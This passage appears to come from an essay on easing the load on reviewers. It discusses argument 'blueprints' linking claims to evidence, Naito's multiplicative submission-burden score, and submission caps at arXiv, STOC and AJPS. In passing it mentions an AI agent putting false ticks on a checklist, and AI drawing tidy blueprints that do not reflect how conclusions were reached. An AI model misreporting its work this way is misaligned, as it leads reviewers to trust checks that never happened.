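Another way to reduce checking time is to make a document's structure visible without cutting its content. Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* alongside a paper, a diagram that records each claim and links it to its evidence and assumptions. The idea comes from a planning tool for Lean proofs, which lets contributors work on one small part of a long proof at a time.

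In a blueprint of the bus report, one box would contain the claim that electric buses are cheaper over 12 years. Arrows marked "supports" would lead to it from boxes for the purchase prices, the running costs and the assumed battery life. A reviewer could open the battery box, read the source and judge that link without reading the other 59 pages. If they doubted the link, they could attach a "risk" box, which the consultant would have to answer. Someone else could check the electricity tariff at the same time.

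Ma has built a working prototype that people edit in a browser and AI agents edit through typed commands. The prototype runs about a dozen automatic checks, such as warning when an author marks a claim as supported but has linked nothing to it. These checks cover only the argument's structure, so a person or an AI reviewer still has to decide whether the battery study supports the claim.

In Lijo's model, a blueprint would lower *k*, the time it takes to find an error, so fewer errors would escape. That would be better than a more accurate writer, which mostly saves time. The bus report's unequal cost comparison should be fairly easy to spot, because an arrow would run from a purchase price to the diesel total but not to the electric one. The missing grid connection would have no box, but a short diagram of the argument might at least make a knowledgeable reader wonder where it was.

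Ma accepts several objections. An author can hide a weak argument inside one large box, and the automatic checks can't test whether the division into boxes is sensible. AI can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. Journals might also demand blueprints from authors without saving reviewers any time. Ma also expects most early blueprints to be made after the research. An AI system could then draw a tidy structure that bore little relation to how anyone reached the conclusion, and readers might trust it as participants trusted the false ticks on an agent's checklist.

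Ma acknowledges that we don't yet know whether blueprints help. One proposed test would give some reviewers a paper and others the matching blueprint, then compare how many errors each group finds. The test should also count the time authors spend drawing the blueprint, since saving five reviewers an hour each doesn't justify ten hours of drawing.

### Limiting how much arrives

Shorter and clearer documents don't help a reviewer who receives too many of them. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits how much work reaches reviewers without judging whether it is good. Having AI judge quality would bring back the errors that review is supposed to catch, and having people judge it would use up the reviewers' time.

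Naito's system would estimate the burden of reviewing each submission from features that software can count, such as words, claims and references. It would compute the ratio of each count to that of a typical past submission, then multiply the ratios that are above normal. With equal weights, a paper with twice the usual length and three times the usual number of references would score 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying raises the score sharply when several features are inflated at once, and because below-normal ratios are left out, a short text can't offset an excessive reference list. Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours each period and carry unreviewed submissions over to the next.

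People could still send more or larger submissions than the limit allows, but they would have to spend time on each extra one. Naito illustrates this with an office where a verified person waits two hours for each multiple of the limit, so someone with a submission at eight times the limit would wait 16 hours. An AI system can copy a document 100,000 times but can't wait in the person's place. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while rich applicants could pay others to wait.

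The expected benefit is modest. In a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumptions, the system delayed reviewer overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. The advantage disappeared in most runs if writers learned to evade the score within about six years. Naito chose the ranges for the assumptions without data on how such a score would work in practice, so the three years are not a forecast. The firmer result is that limiting the number of submissions slows the growth of the workload, whereas adding reviewers only postpones the overload. Writers can respond to a limit by putting more into each submission, so Naito would add the score where that happens.

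arXiv is already trying the simplest version. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to nearly 9,000 support tickets.

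Submissions to arXiv did not fall in the first month of the cap. It received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have risen further without the cap, but a limit of two a month doesn't affect the many people who submit only one. The cap applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different coauthors submit.

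Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle. She argues that moderators' available hours now determine how much research arXiv publishes each month, even though AI lets careful researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of a researcher's monthly limit. A limit that ignores quality will hold back some good work, but arXiv's volunteers can't screen an unlimited number of papers properly. Without a cap, everyone would face delays or careless screening, including authors who submit once a year. The cap also gives prolific authors a reason to choose their best two papers, and they know their own work better than a moderator does.

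Other institutions also cap submissions. STOC limits each author to five papers, and the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) introduced a limit in November, citing AI's effect on tasks such as assembling a literature review and cleaning data. Courts have less freedom to do this because people have a right to bring a case. Naito points out that courts instead limit the length of some briefs and require persistent abusers to get a judge's permission before filing.

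A company can set limits more easily than arXiv or a court can, because the manager decides what staff and consultants should send. A manager who spends ten hours a week checking, at five minutes a claim, can check every claim in three 40-claim reports, or fewer than a third of the claims in one 400-claim report.
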